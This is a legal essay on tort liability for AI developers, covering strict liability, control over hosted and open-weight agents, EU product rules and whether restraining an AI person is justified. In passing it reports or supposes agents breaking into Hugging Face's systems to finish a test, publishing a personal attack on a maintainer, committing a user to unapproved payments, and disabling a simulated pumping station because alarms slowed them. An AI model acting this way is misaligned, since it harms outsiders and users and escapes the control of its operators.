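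The older Restatement (Second) is more flexible. Its section 520 lists six factors:

- how high the risk is
- how great the harm is likely to be
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk
- how common the activity is
- whether it suits the place where people carry it on
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community

An activity need not satisfy all six factors. Courts usually ask first whether reasonable care is enough to deal with the risk, and if it is, they apply negligence instead of strict liability.

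In *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, Henson (2024) applies these factors to software that helps hospitals choose patients for extra care. A 2019 study had found that the software was less likely to select Black patients than healthier white patients. The software predicted how much a patient would cost, and Black patients had historically spent less on healthcare. Doctors had no access to the data behind the predictions, so Henson argues that they could not have eliminated the risk by taking care.

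Her example is a poor one for strict liability. Once the manufacturer knew about the problem, it worked with the researchers on a version that also predicted patients' health, which reduced the bias by 84%. Strict liability is meant for dangers that care cannot remove, and the manufacturer could mostly remove this one. Henson points out that correcting one bias may create others that nobody has noticed, but most repairs to complicated machinery carry a similar risk.

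She wants to change the test for AI anyway. Among other things, she would drop the factors about common usage and place, so a developer could not avoid strict liability merely because its product had become popular.

### Why make a careful developer pay?

The simplest argument for strict liability is about fairness. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares developing advanced AI with blasting and with keeping a pet tiger. Someone who loses a hand to the neighbour's tiger expects compensation even if the neighbour took reasonable precautions.

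Ramakrishnan discusses two more of Weil's arguments. The first, from a manuscript dated July 2026, is that a victim suing for negligence must identify a precaution the developer should have taken. If an agent does something harmful that current science could neither predict nor prevent, there was no such precaution, and the victim loses. The second is that even a victim who shows that the developer should have tested the model for longer may be unable to prove that longer testing would have prevented her injury, because nobody can trace what happened inside the model.

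Ramakrishnan answers the first argument by saying that releasing an unpredictable model may itself be careless. In the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket on a ground at all if they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk. Pennsylvania's highest court held in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

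He points out that courts often relax the rules of proof when the defendant was clearly careless. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a sailor fell overboard, and the crew had last seen him more than five hours before they noticed he was missing. The captain decided not to attempt a rescue. Nobody could prove that a search would have saved him, but the court awarded full damages.

Even with these answers, negligence law leaves some victims to bear their own losses. Releasing a risky model is negligent only if the risk was unreasonable given what the developer knew or should have known, and some reasonable releases will still cause harm. The developer chose to take the risk and expected to profit from it, which is a good reason to make the developer pay.

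Porcaro makes a more practical argument, that strict liability would spare judges and juries from having to decipher cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care required, as they may have to in a negligence case. He suggests making the company that hosts a model and the customer who uses it jointly liable, so that a victim could recover full damages from either. Strict liability would simplify some trials, but a victim would still have to prove that the agent caused the harm. Ramakrishnan suspects that when the evidence of causation was unclear, judges would take the developer's carelessness into account without saying so.

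### What strict liability might discourage

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that a developer would pay for all the harm its model did while collecting only part of the benefit. Suppose a developer is deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. Most people who ask will benefit, but the developer earns little from each, and one user who deliberately takes an overdose might cost it millions. The developer's safest course is to make the model refuse far too often. Under negligence, it would pay only if providing the answer was unreasonable.

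Weil has suggested that governments could subsidise the kinds of AI that benefit the public. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would make the developer richer without changing its reasons for refusing to discuss medicine. To change them, a subsidy would have to reward particular kinds of answer in particular circumstances, and he doubts any legislature will create such a subsidy.

This objection is strong for chatbots but weaker for tests in which agents practise breaking into computers. Such tests benefit the public, since a developer that skips them may release something dangerous without knowing it. But a developer that is also strictly liable for the models it releases has its own reason to test them before release.

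A legislature could therefore limit strict liability to a few especially dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone could draw the line clearly. He compares a model that can attack vital infrastructure by itself, one that can find weaknesses in sophisticated code, and one that can find them only in simple code. He thinks the real difference between them is how much risk they create, which negligence law already considers. It seems this difficulty can be overcome, since Britain uses a list to decide which animals need a licence and a legislature could list abilities too, though it would have to update the list much more often.

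Strict liability also works badly when a disaster would cost more than the developer owns. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a model that might cause $200 billion in harm. It can choose between three safety programmes, and his figures lead to the following expected costs under strict liability:

| Safety programme | Price | Chance of disaster | Total expected cost to the developer | Total expected cost to everyone |
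|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society as a whole, but the developer would choose the basic one because the developer cannot lose more than $5 billion. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule would give the developer a significant reason to choose either of the better programmes, since a careful developer might keep its assets after a disaster.

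His figures support this only for the advanced programme. If a court would accept that programme as reasonable care, the developer would spend $50 million on it and face no liability, compared with an expected cost of $60 million for the basic programme. But if the court would accept only the comprehensive programme, the developer would still save money by choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy.

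Compulsory insurance might do more. Henson proposes a scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires American nuclear operators to buy insurance. If an accident costs more than the first layer of insurance covers, every operator contributes to the rest, up to a limit. If an insurer had to cover the whole $200 billion and could tell good safety programmes from bad ones, it would charge so much more for the riskier programmes that the comprehensive one would become the developer's cheapest choice. But Henson's scheme would also limit the industry's total liability, so the same problem would arise for any disaster above the limit.

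Strict liability's effect on whether developers investigate risks is harder to judge. Negligence gives them a reason not to learn about risks that a claimant could later accuse them of ignoring. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability could discourage investigation even more, even though a developer would have to pay whether or not it knew about the risk. If the victim only has to prove that the model caused her injury, evidence of causation costs the developer more.

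His example is a developer deciding whether to let anyone download its model. If criminals use a downloaded copy in a cyberattack, the victims may never find out which model it was. If the developer instead keeps the model on its own computers, it can record how people use it, and those records could help the victims. Both kinds of liability therefore give the developer some reason to allow downloads, even though that is riskier. But under negligence, a court might find that choice careless, which gives the developer a reason against it that strict liability would not.

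A developer that expects to pay for injuries has a strong reason to discover dangers early, even if it would prefer that nobody else heard about them. Strict liability could therefore encourage developers to test privately but discourage them from keeping good records. A separate law requiring them to keep records and report incidents would address the record-keeping problem without weakening the incentive to test.

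### Why an agent makes an awkward employee

Anat Lior, in *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), prefers to compare AI systems with employees, which would make developers vicariously liable for them, as employers are for their staff. One advantage is that this liability could cover an AI agent's frauds, whereas negligence law usually gives strangers no claim for purely financial loss.

Vicarious liability would make the developer's liability depend on facts about the agent that should not matter. Suppose someone sends an agent online to buy party supplies, and it defrauds a stranger in an unrelated conversation. Employers are not usually liable for what employees do in an independent course of conduct, so vicarious liability might not cover the fraud even if the developer had carelessly released an agent prone to it.

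In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a model tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat. If the model invented the answer, a court might call it negligent. If it found the answer in a faulty database that the developer supplied, it may have behaved reasonably, and then there would be no tort for which the developer could be vicariously liable. He rightly thinks it absurd that supplying a faulty database should help the developer avoid liability.

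The agents that attacked Hugging Face would be an easier case for Lior because they were trying to finish a test OpenAI had given them. An employee who broke into a rival's office to complete a report might well be acting in the course of employment. Even so, asking what OpenAI should have done is more direct than deciding what kind of employees its agents were.

### What courts and legislatures may do

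In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Calo thinks the threat of such claims can still improve developers' precautions, as it has in computer security.

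English courts seem no more likely to impose strict liability on AI developers. UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) considers whether they might adapt *Rylands v. Fletcher* for AI. The case for doing so is that an escaped agent is likely to do mischief, and a victim may be unable to discover what went wrong inside it. But English courts now treat *Rylands* as a branch of nuisance law for isolated escapes from land. The blog concludes that a new rule is unlikely because most victims could already sue in negligence.

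A company whose systems an AI agent has entered might also sue for trespass to goods. In a 2026 case, a critic of the Saudi government won on that basis after Saudi Arabia infected his phones with spyware. That intrusion was deliberate, and no English court has yet decided whether an unintended intrusion by an AI agent would be trespass.

These predictions could change after a disaster. The judges decided *Rylands* soon after a reservoir burst in 1864 and killed 238 people. Calo's prediction also depends on judges continuing to see AI as useful.

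Legislatures can create strict liability without waiting for a suitable case. A new European directive on defective products covers AI placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It would not help a company in Hugging Face's position, because it protects only consumers, and even they must prove that the product was defective.

An American legislature could go further and make developers strictly liable for harm from certain AI abilities, as Ramakrishnan notes. Victims would then not have to show that building AI agents was abnormally dangerous.

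### Would strict liability require restraint?

Under strict liability, a developer would have to pay if its agent escaped and injured somebody, even if it had confined the agent as securely as anyone could. But it would owe nothing for letting the agent roam freely until the agent did some harm. Like the keeper of a tiger, the developer could do as it liked as long as it paid for the harm, and a frightened neighbour could not rely on strict liability alone to have the agent shut down.

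Strict liability would, however, change which tests were worth running for the developer. In the earlier example of an agent that might escape and cause $100 million of damage, monitoring cost $0.2 million and left $1.5 million in expected damage. A strictly liable developer would still choose monitoring, because isolation would cost it more overall. But suppose the test is worth only $1 million to the developer. Under negligence, the developer gains $0.8 million by running the test with monitoring, and other people bear the remaining risk. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose $0.7 million, so it would cancel the test.

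Cancelling the test restrains the agent more reliably than any precaution, but strict liability only makes cancelling the cheaper choice. An overconfident developer can still run the test, and accepting the risk of having to pay does not in itself breach a duty. The financial pressure is also weakest for disasters that would bankrupt the developer, when the public most needs the agent restrained. Only the duty of care or a statute can require the developer to restrain it.

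## Who is in charge of an AI agent once others use or copy it?

A duty of care can only require a developer to take precautions that it is able to take. A developer that runs an agent on its own computers can switch the agent off. But if it has also published the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run the model, anyone can download them and run a copy that the developer cannot switch off.

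Courts tied the duties of grandparents and parole officers to the control they had over the dangerous person. Control over an AI agent depends mostly on whose computers it runs on and whose tools it uses:

| Where the agent runs | What the developer can see | What the developer can stop or change | Who else can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the developer's firm | Whatever it chooses to record | The model, its tools and its access, unless a copy has got out | Usually nobody |
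| On the developer's servers, for the public | Users' requests and the agent's responses | The model and any user's access | The user, for their own task |
| On the developer's servers, using a business customer's tools | Messages to and from the model, but not always what the tools do | The model and the customer's access, but not the tools | The customer |
| On other people's computers, from open weights | Only what people report | Nothing in copies already downloaded | Whoever runs the copy |

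Developers use their most powerful models inside their own firms, mainly to speed up AI research. The developer is then the only custodian, so a court can expect it to monitor the agent, limit its access and shut it down if necessary. Such an agent can still hurt outsiders. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer using an unreleased model to sell its other products on public message boards. The model agrees with a man's psychotic delusions about his brother, and the man attacks the brother, who could sue the developer for negligence.

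A developer that keeps a dangerous model to itself must also take reasonable care to protect it from theft. Ramakrishnan cites *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which the Supreme Court of Florida recognised a similar duty for those who possess anthrax.

When members of the public use an agent through the developer's website, the developer still runs the model. It can look for suspicious requests, check users' identities, retrain the model and suspend accounts, so its duty of care continues for as long as it offers the service. The duty covers the conduct of the developer's staff as well as the design of its software. If a filter flags a user who is planning an attack, and the employee who should review the alert is a week behind, the developer may be negligent even if the model's design is faultless.

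When a business connects an AI agent to its own tools, control is divided between the business and the developer. Suppose a heating company lets an agent adjust the boilers in several hundred flats. The developer can cut off the company's access to the agent, but it may not know that the agent controls boilers or that one is overheating. The heating company can see the temperatures and disconnect the agent. It should probably fit a device that keeps every boiler within safe limits whatever the agent does. The developer is more likely to discover that its model exceeds temperature limits when told to save money, and it can correct the model or tell its customers. Both companies owe the tenants a duty of care, but they need to take different precautions.

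If the heating company had downloaded the model instead, the developer could not cut off its access. Ramakrishnan describes publishing the weights as irreversible. Anyone with modest technical skill can remove a downloaded model's safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor or correct the copies.

### Responsibility for the decision to release

A developer that has published a model's weights is no longer the custodian of the copies in any useful sense, so there is no point in requiring it to shut down an agent on a stranger's computer. But publishing the weights was the developer's own act, and people ordinarily owe a duty of care when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm.

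In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer publishes a model without properly testing whether it encourages self-harm. A teenager downloads the model, which persuades them to self-harm. The developer could not have interrupted that conversation. It was careless earlier, when it published the model, and at that point it still had full control.

A court would judge the decision by what the developer knew or should have known at the time. The developer should have known that it would be unable to correct its mistakes. Ramakrishnan notes that people may discover how to get the most out of a model only after its release. A careful developer would therefore try to remove the safeguards itself before publishing, to see what a criminal could then do with the model.

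The developer could also release the model in stages. Anthropic gave one powerful model to selected organisations, including those that run critical infrastructure, before releasing it more widely. This gives the organisations time to repair weaknesses in their systems, and the developer can still decide against a wider release.

### The liquid oxygen case

French law can divide responsibility for a dangerous thing between its maker and the person handling it. The custodian of a thing is strictly liable for the damage it causes. *Overview France*, a report from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, explains that the custodian is whoever has the power to use, direct and control the thing. This definition comes from a 1941 case in which a thief stole a doctor's car and fatally injured a postman with it. The doctor was no longer the car's custodian because the theft had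 deprived him of its use, direction and control.

*Risks and Uncertainties of Scientific Innovations in French Liability Law* (Vergès, 2014) describes a harder case from 1956, in which a cylinder of liquid oxygen exploded while a carrier was unloading it, and nobody could find out why. The carrier had physical possession, but the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, treated the manufacturer as the custodian because the manufacturer had kept supervision and control of this unusual kind of container. French lawyers distinguish between custody of a thing's structure and custody of its behaviour. On this view, the manufacturer is responsible for defects inside the cylinder, and the carrier for how it handles the cylinder.

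The developer of the heating agent would have custody of its structure, including the tendencies it acquired in training, while the heating company would have custody of its behaviour, including the instructions and tools it gave the agent. The developer would pay if a flat overheated because of a flaw from training, and the company would pay if it had told the agent to keep every flat at 40°C. A book from the French publisher Éditions ENI also suggests that responsibility for AI may fall on the designer instead of the end user.

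The distinction can also help when nobody can explain what went wrong. In the Cour de cassation's *Dame Pouyanne v. Société anonyme Volcker* (1981), a bottle of cider exploded and injured a woman in the shop where she worked. The court of appeal rejected her claim because her own testimony was the only evidence that the bottle had exploded by itself. The Cour de cassation annulled that decision. The bottle was dangerous in itself, so she did not have to prove that nothing outside it had caused the explosion. According to a note published with the translation, courts presume an internal defect if the exact cause is unknown, and the custodian of the structure is liable unless it can prove otherwise. A similar presumption would greatly help someone injured by an agent whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct.

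French courts might not extend the distinction to AI. They apply it to things with a dangerous "internal dynamism", such as gas canisters, and have refused to apply it to medicines, supermarket trolleys and cigarettes. An agent that pursues goals by itself seems to fit that description better than a trolley does. But a leading French scholar quoted by BIICL wrote in 2007 that the distinction had practically become obsolete. Software also may not count as a thing for this purpose. The courts have included electricity and X-rays, but the French Ministry of Justice's *Reform Bill on Civil Liability* (2017) proposed limiting the rule to "corporeal things".

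The comparison with the cylinder is also imperfect because a developer can retrain a model on its own servers at any time, whereas the oxygen company could not alter the cylinder while the carrier was unloading it. Someone who downloads the weights can retrain the model too, and should then be responsible for its structure to the extent that they changed it.

### Warnings and recalls

Manufacturers sometimes learn of a danger after they have sold the product. In *Comstock v. General Motors* (1959), the company had discovered that the power brakes on some 1953 Buicks could fail. It told dealers to repair any affected car that came in but did not tell the owners. One owner's brakes failed, and he took the car to a dealer. A mechanic there forgot about the brakes, drove the car and seriously injured a colleague. The Supreme Court of Michigan held that General Motors should have warned the owners.

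Section 10 of the 1998 Restatement volume on products liability includes a duty to warn after sale. The duty applies if the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, can identify people who need a warning and are probably unaware of the danger, and can reach them with a warning they can act on. The risk must also be great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The duty to recall is much narrower. Under section 11, a seller is liable for carelessness over a recall only if a government order specifically required the recall or the seller undertook it voluntarily.

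These sections cover products, and it is not settled whether AI models are products. Ramakrishnan reports that a federal trial court in Florida held in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) that a chatbot is one.

If they do apply, the developer of the heating agent would have little excuse not to warn its business customers, since it knows who they are and can email them. A developer that has published its model's weights may not know who has them. It can post a notice on the download page and remove the faulty version, but some users will never see the notice. A warning can also do harm. If the developer announces that its model can easily be made to write malicious software, the announcement will inform criminals as well as their potential victims, and the criminals are unlikely to delete their copies.

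The narrow duty to recall makes sense for tractors, because getting thousands of them back from their owners is expensive. A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers much more cheaply, but an injured person would hardly need a duty to recall in that case. A developer that keeps running a model it knows is dangerous creates a new risk every day, which is enough for an ordinary duty of care. It should still consider how to withdraw the model, because an agent that controls boilers in January may need a replacement first.

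### Updates under the European directive

The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024/2853) on defective products, adopted in 2024, classes software as a product, even when people use it over the internet, and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new rules cover only products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026.

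A manufacturer normally has a defence if the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. This is reasonable for a toaster, which the manufacturer cannot alter after selling it. But under the directive, a product remains within the manufacturer's control while the manufacturer "retains the ability to supply software updates or upgrades". Article 11 removes the defence if the defect comes from an update within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe.

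Suppose the heating agent is safe when it goes on sale in January, but in March somebody finds a way to take control of it. The developer could supply a fix but does not. In June, an intruder uses the weakness to start a fire in a tenant's flat. The developer cannot escape liability by proving that the agent was safe in January.

However, the directive does not require the developer to supply the fix, since it imposes no obligation to provide updates (recital 51, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles). The developer only has to pay for the harm, like a tiger's keeper under strict liability.

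Free and open-source software is exempt from the directive if the developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. If a company then builds the software into a commercial product, that company, not the original developer, is liable for defects in the software. The developer loses the exemption by charging for the software, and usually also by taking users' personal data in exchange for it.

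A developer that has published a model's weights can offer a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Where the exemption does not apply, a manufacturer should not, under Recital 51, be liable for an owner's failure to install a safety update. That gives the developer a reason to publish corrections even though it no longer controls the copies.

A business that alters an agent can itself become liable for damage the agent causes. The chart *EU Product Liability Directive 101* explains that someone who substantially alters a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market or into service, is liable for it. They are not liable for damage that comes from a part the alteration did not affect. More than one company can be liable for the same damage.

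### Dividing responsibility with the user

The directive does not cover purely financial loss, so it would not have helped Sebastian Heyneman, a user of an AI agent. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts a *New York Times* report that Heyneman asked the agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He said he could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

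Yao proposes dividing responsibility according to how the person and the agent worked together. If the person controls each step, the agent is a tool, and the ordinary law on defective products and warnings applies. If they plan together, courts could borrow from the rules on independent contractors and professional advisers, which depend on who controlled the work and who relied on whose expertise. If the agent drifts beyond what the user could reasonably have endorsed, the user is like an employer whose employee was acting for his own purposes. Yao would then look to strict products liability, which falls on the developer.

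Courts would use the interaction log to find where the agent departed from its task. The type of interaction can change during it. In February 2026, a software maintainer rejected a coding agent's contribution, and the agent reportedly wrote and published a personal attack on him. Its operator had told it to find bugs, respond to other programmers and write a blog, but had not reviewed the post.

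The log would be good evidence in a case like this, but liability should not depend on it alone. Even if the agent drifted, the operator may have been careless in letting it publish posts that nobody had read. An employer can likewise be liable for supervising an employee badly, even when he is not vicariously liable for what the employee did. There may also be no log, because with open weights the person running the agent can usually choose whether to keep one, and someone who plans to misuse the agent has good reason not to.

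Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, doubt that courts can always separate the person's contribution from the AI's. Where courts cannot, Mukherjee and Chang would replace the inquiry into causation with strict liability for businesses, or with no-fault compensation schemes for particular industries. The injured person could then be paid without waiting for an expert to reconstruct the agent's decisions, but someone would still have to decide how much the developer and the heating company should each pay. That decision may be fairly easy in many cases. For example, nobody has to study the model if the company's records show that an employee set the temperature to 40°C.

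The injured person may care less about exactly how responsibility is divided than about whether everyone can pay. Suppose a jury awards a tenant $1 million and finds the heating company 60% responsible and the developer 40%. In some American states, she could collect the whole sum from the developer, which could then claim $600,000 from the heating company. In others, each company owes only its own share, so she would lose $600,000 if the heating company were bankrupt.

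### Does it pay to give up control?

If duties depend on control, a developer may be able to avoid them by giving up control. It could publish its weights instead of running the model for customers, or build an agent it cannot stop. The rule that protected Kenneth Pierce's absent father, but not the mother he lived with, creates a similar incentive for families.

But a developer that publishes its model's weights has, unlike the father, done something that exposes other people to danger. A court can count the loss of control as one of the risks of publishing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody will discover a serious flaw in a model after its release. A developer that runs the model itself can correct the flaw after $5 million of damage, but if it has published the weights, the flaw will cause $50 million. The expected damage is $0.5 million in the first case and $5 million in the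 second, so publishing is justified only if it brings at least $4.5 million of extra benefits. Similarly, a developer that leaves out a cheap off switch has failed to take an obvious precaution, and it cannot defend itself by saying that it had no way to stop the agent.

Publishing may have benefits of that size. Ramakrishnan notes that independent researchers often need the weights to study how a model works, and that open models may stop a few large companies from dominating the industry. If publishing was reasonable and the flaw then appears, the developer may have to warn the public but cannot correct the copies. A developer running the same model on its own servers would have to act or face liability for the remaining $45 million of damage. Giving up control therefore still gives the developer some legal advantage, and victims may also find it harder to prove which model hurt them.

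In Europe the advantage is larger for developers that qualify for the open-source exemption, although a victim can still sue them for negligence under national law. A company that publishes a model to attract customers for its other products might not qualify. A legislature that wanted to remove the advantage for the most dangerous models could prohibit developers from publishing those models' weights.

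## Would the duty to restrain survive if the AI were a moral agent?

A developer that keeps a dangerous AI agent on its own servers made the danger and can also stop it. Courts have treated each of these facts as a reason to impose a duty. Together they support a short argument that the developer must restrain the agent:

1. The developer created a dangerous agent, or has one under its control.
2. Anyone who creates such a danger, or takes charge of it, owes reasonable care to the people it could injure.
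3. In this case, reasonable care requires restraining the agent.
4. So the developer owes those people restraint, and is not free to let the agent loose if it prefers.

Step 2 is the legal rule, while the truth of steps 1 and 3 depends on the agent. Suppose an agent looks for weaknesses in the software that runs waterworks, and in two of its first fifty trials it shut down a simulated pumping station because the alarms were slowing its work. Keeping it off live networks would burden the developer little, and a real shutdown could leave a hospital without water. Step 3 is therefore true of this agent, though it would be false of one that writes crossword clues.

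The four steps don't cover what the developer owes the agent. That omission is a problem if the agent is a person rather than a thing.

### If the AI is a thing

An AI agent is for now "mere property", as *Operational Agency* (2026) puts it. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) explains that when an object causes harm, the law normally looks for a person who is responsible. For the waterworks agent, that person is the developer, so the argument for a duty to restrain applies without changes.

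The duty to restrain would survive if the AI became a moral agent, meaning a being that can understand and act on moral reasons and that others can hold responsible. The law decides whom to treat as a person separately from the question of moral agency, and for centuries it treated enslaved people as property although they were plainly moral agents. In a related distinction, Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, separates moral status, which concerns what others owe a being, from legal agency, which concerns whether it can hold rights and duties in law. Animals may have moral status without legal agency, and the reverse is true of corporations.

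A legislature could also protect AI systems without making them persons, much as animal-welfare laws protect animals. Such a law might forbid a developer from keeping an agent in a state resembling pain, but allow the developer to switch it off. It would limit the methods of restraint without giving the agent a right to go free.

There may be good reason for such a law. *AI Welfare*, a review of recent research, credits Long, Sebo and Sims (2025) with identifying a structural tension between AI safety and AI welfare. *AI Welfare Risks* argues that restricting the behaviour of AI systems that have welfare could harm them. Neither problem depends on whether a court would call the system a person.

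### If the AI is a person

Legal scholars disagree about whether the law should ever treat AI systems as persons. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, argues that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, but that none has to and all should refrain for now. Sebo, in *Insects, AI Systems, and the Future of Legal Personhood*, thinks that existing ideas about personhood and risk commit the law to treating insects and some future AI systems as persons. He expects the legal tools for respecting them to differ greatly from those for humans, so a court that recognised an AI as a person would not have to give it every right a human has.

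Chesterman's main worry is that developers would use AI systems' legal personhood to avoid liability. A carmaker, for example, could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing. A legislature can prevent this by keeping developers liable for their own carelessness even if their AI agents are also liable. The young offenders on Brownsea Island were persons, and the Home Office still had to answer for its own officers' carelessness.

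If the AI were a person, the developer's duty to restrain it would rest more on the developer's control over it and less on having created it. Kenneth Pierce's parents created him, but the Indiana court did not think that this alone obliged them to control him at the age of 20. A developer could make the same argument about an AI that had become like an independent adult, but the argument would be weaker because the developer chose how to train the agent and saw it shut down the pumping station in tests. In that respect, the developer is closer to the host who drugs a guest. In any case, while the agent remains on its servers, the developer has taken charge of someone it knows to be dangerous, and has far more control than any parole officer.

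So the duty to outsiders probably survives at step 2. Step 3 becomes harder to establish, because the burden of a precaution now includes the burden on the AI. In the earlier example, isolating an agent cost the developer $2 million. If the agent is a person, isolation also cuts it off from everyone outside, and a court would have to give that loss some weight, though nobody knows how much.

Some limits would need little justification even if the AI were a moral agent. Like a human stranger, the waterworks agent has no claim to the password for a pumping station, so a developer that withholds it is only declining to give the agent something. Locking the agent in, reading its thoughts, retraining it or switching it off would need more justification, because each would interfere with the agent itself.

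### Switching off and deleting

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari are among those who fear that rights for AI would outlaw an off-switch. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) reply that American law could recognise some AI systems as persons and still require them to have an off-switch. They do not think any current system qualifies, and they do not recommend building one that would.

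Alexander and Simon first set aside corporate persons. A state creates a corporation and can dissolve it, so an AI with only that status would already have an off-switch. The harder case is an AI that the law recognises as a natural person, as it does a human being, because a state cannot dissolve a natural person. They suppose that such an AI would have a fundamental right to continue existing, and they weigh that right against humans' right to have their governments protect them.

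Alexander and Simon's solution depends on the difference between suspending an AI and deleting it. If the developer stops the agent but saves its weights and current state, the agent can later resume where it left off, so suspension restricts its liberty without ending its existence. The law already restricts people's liberty to protect others, through involuntary commitment, quarantine and pretrial detention, provided that it follows fair procedures. Alexander and Simon would allow suspension on similar terms, with periodic or continual reviews of whether the AI is still dangerous. Permanent deletion would be much harder to justify.

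A suspended AI may lose less than a human detainee, who has to live through the detention and never gets the time back. But an agent that resumes after thirty years may still find that its friends are dead and its work is obsolete. If nobody ever restarts it, suspension is hard to tell from deletion. Somebody also has to keep the saved copy safe, and the developer may go bankrupt.

Another difficulty with the comparison is that quarantine and commitment are powers of the state. A private company cannot quarantine its neighbour, and a developer would need a statute or court order to suspend an AI person, as English hospitals needed the Mental Health Act to commit patients.

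Retraining doesn't fit either category. It leaves the system running, but it may change the agent's values so much that the agent has good reason to regard it as a kind of destruction. Alexander and Simon include a right to a single identity, "with both integrity and autonomy", among the rights an AI person might have. A developer that now treats retraining as the mildest remedy might then need more justification for it than for a week's suspension.

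The answer also depends on what counts as one AI. A single model can run as thousands of copies, many lasting only a few minutes. If each of the 1,200 agents that used OpenAI's message board had been a person, ending the test would have meant suspending 1,200 people. Alexander and Simon think that such copies lack the lasting identity that personhood requires. They expect the question to be easier for a robot with its own memory and hardware that nobody can back up.

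A developer that is unsure whether its agent is a person can suspend the agent and keep the saved copy instead of deleting it. Storing the copy is fairly cheap, and provided nobody steals it, the people at risk are as safe as they would be if it were deleted. If the agent later turns out to have had a right to exist, the developer can restore it.

### Can danger to others justify confining an innocent AI?

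The developer's duty to outsiders cannot by itself cancel the AI's claims, for the same reason that the hospital's duty to the woman across the road gave it no right to hold its patient. This does not refute the argument, since step 4 concerns only the people at risk. But if the waterworks agent is a person, the developer also needs a ground for restraint that holds against the agent's own claims. The obvious ground is that the agent is dangerous.

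Bradley and Saad's *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) explains why a developer may have trouble relying on this. They imagine Emma, a conscious computer emulation of a human brain, which a company builds in 2080 from scans of thousands of volunteers. The company tests whether she is safe by deceiving her into thinking she has escaped, and when she makes a choice it dislikes, it erases her memory and adjusts her mind. She says she would prefer to leave, but the company's security measures stop her. Bradley and Saad count ten ways the company plausibly wrongs her, including confining her although she is innocent. They also argue that the company can hardly plead self-defence for destroying her, since it created her knowing that she would be dangerous. The same objection seems to apply to confining her.

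But the developer's fault does not weaken other people's claim to protection. The drugged guest's neighbour, who did not drug him, may lock her door against him or call the police. Quarantine confines people who have done nothing wrong. A state could therefore be justified in restraining an innocent AI, or in authorising the developer to do it, even if the developer had no right to cite the danger to itself as a justification.

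The developer's fault should instead affect what it owes the AI in return. Like the shipowner in *Vincent* who had to pay for damage to the dock, a developer might be allowed to confine an AI person and still owe it compensation, perhaps as better conditions and serious work towards its release.

Consent would be another ground for restraint. Alexander and Simon include the ability to make and keep promises among their possible criteria for personhood, and an AI with that ability could promise to accept an off-switch, much as a patient can agree to stay on the ward. Bradley and Saad are rightly sceptical of consent that the developer has trained into the AI, particularly when the developer's tests depend on keeping the AI misinformed. The agreement would mean more if the AI had a real chance to refuse and the developer would not then retrain it until it agreed.

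If nothing entitles the developer to restrain the AI, a court could find that the developer has no duty at all, as in *McKenna*, or limit the duty to lawful measures such as warning the water companies, withholding passwords and applying for a court order.

### Why build it at all?

A developer seems to owe others a duty of care rather than a duty of restraint, because one way it can take care to protect the water supply is never to build the agent, which involves restraining nothing.

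This is a good objection before training begins, because the developer can still leave the agent unbuilt or build it with adequate safeguards. Once the agent exists and can act, the developer can decline to run it, but shutting an agent down is itself a form of restraint. At that point, the objection shows only that the developer may choose among effective restraints.

If an AI would be a person, the earlier choice of whether to build it matters more. Building it and then leaving it switched off permanently may wrong it very seriously, while never building it wrongs no AI, because none exists to be wronged. Bradley and Saad conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating AI systems that merit moral consideration, at least until developers know how to treat them ethically. Alexander and Simon accept that a ban may be the best plan and describe their own proposal as a plan B.

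Tort law could support a similar conclusion. A reasonable developer might not build an agent if it can foresee that the agent may be dangerous and that it may have no lawful way to restrain the agent. Lord Reid reasoned similarly about cricket grounds that nobody could use safely. Anyone the agent later injured could then argue that the developer was careless to build it, without having to show that the developer should have unlawfully locked up a person.

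A developer may argue that a less scrupulous rival will build the agent anyway. Bradley and Saad point out that this argument helps create the race it describes, because every company can make it about the others. They admit that this may not settle the matter. If a rival were about to release something much worse, building a safer agent first might save lives. But the developer would need evidence that the rival was about to do so, and would still owe reasonable care in what it built.

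### What a creator owes its creation

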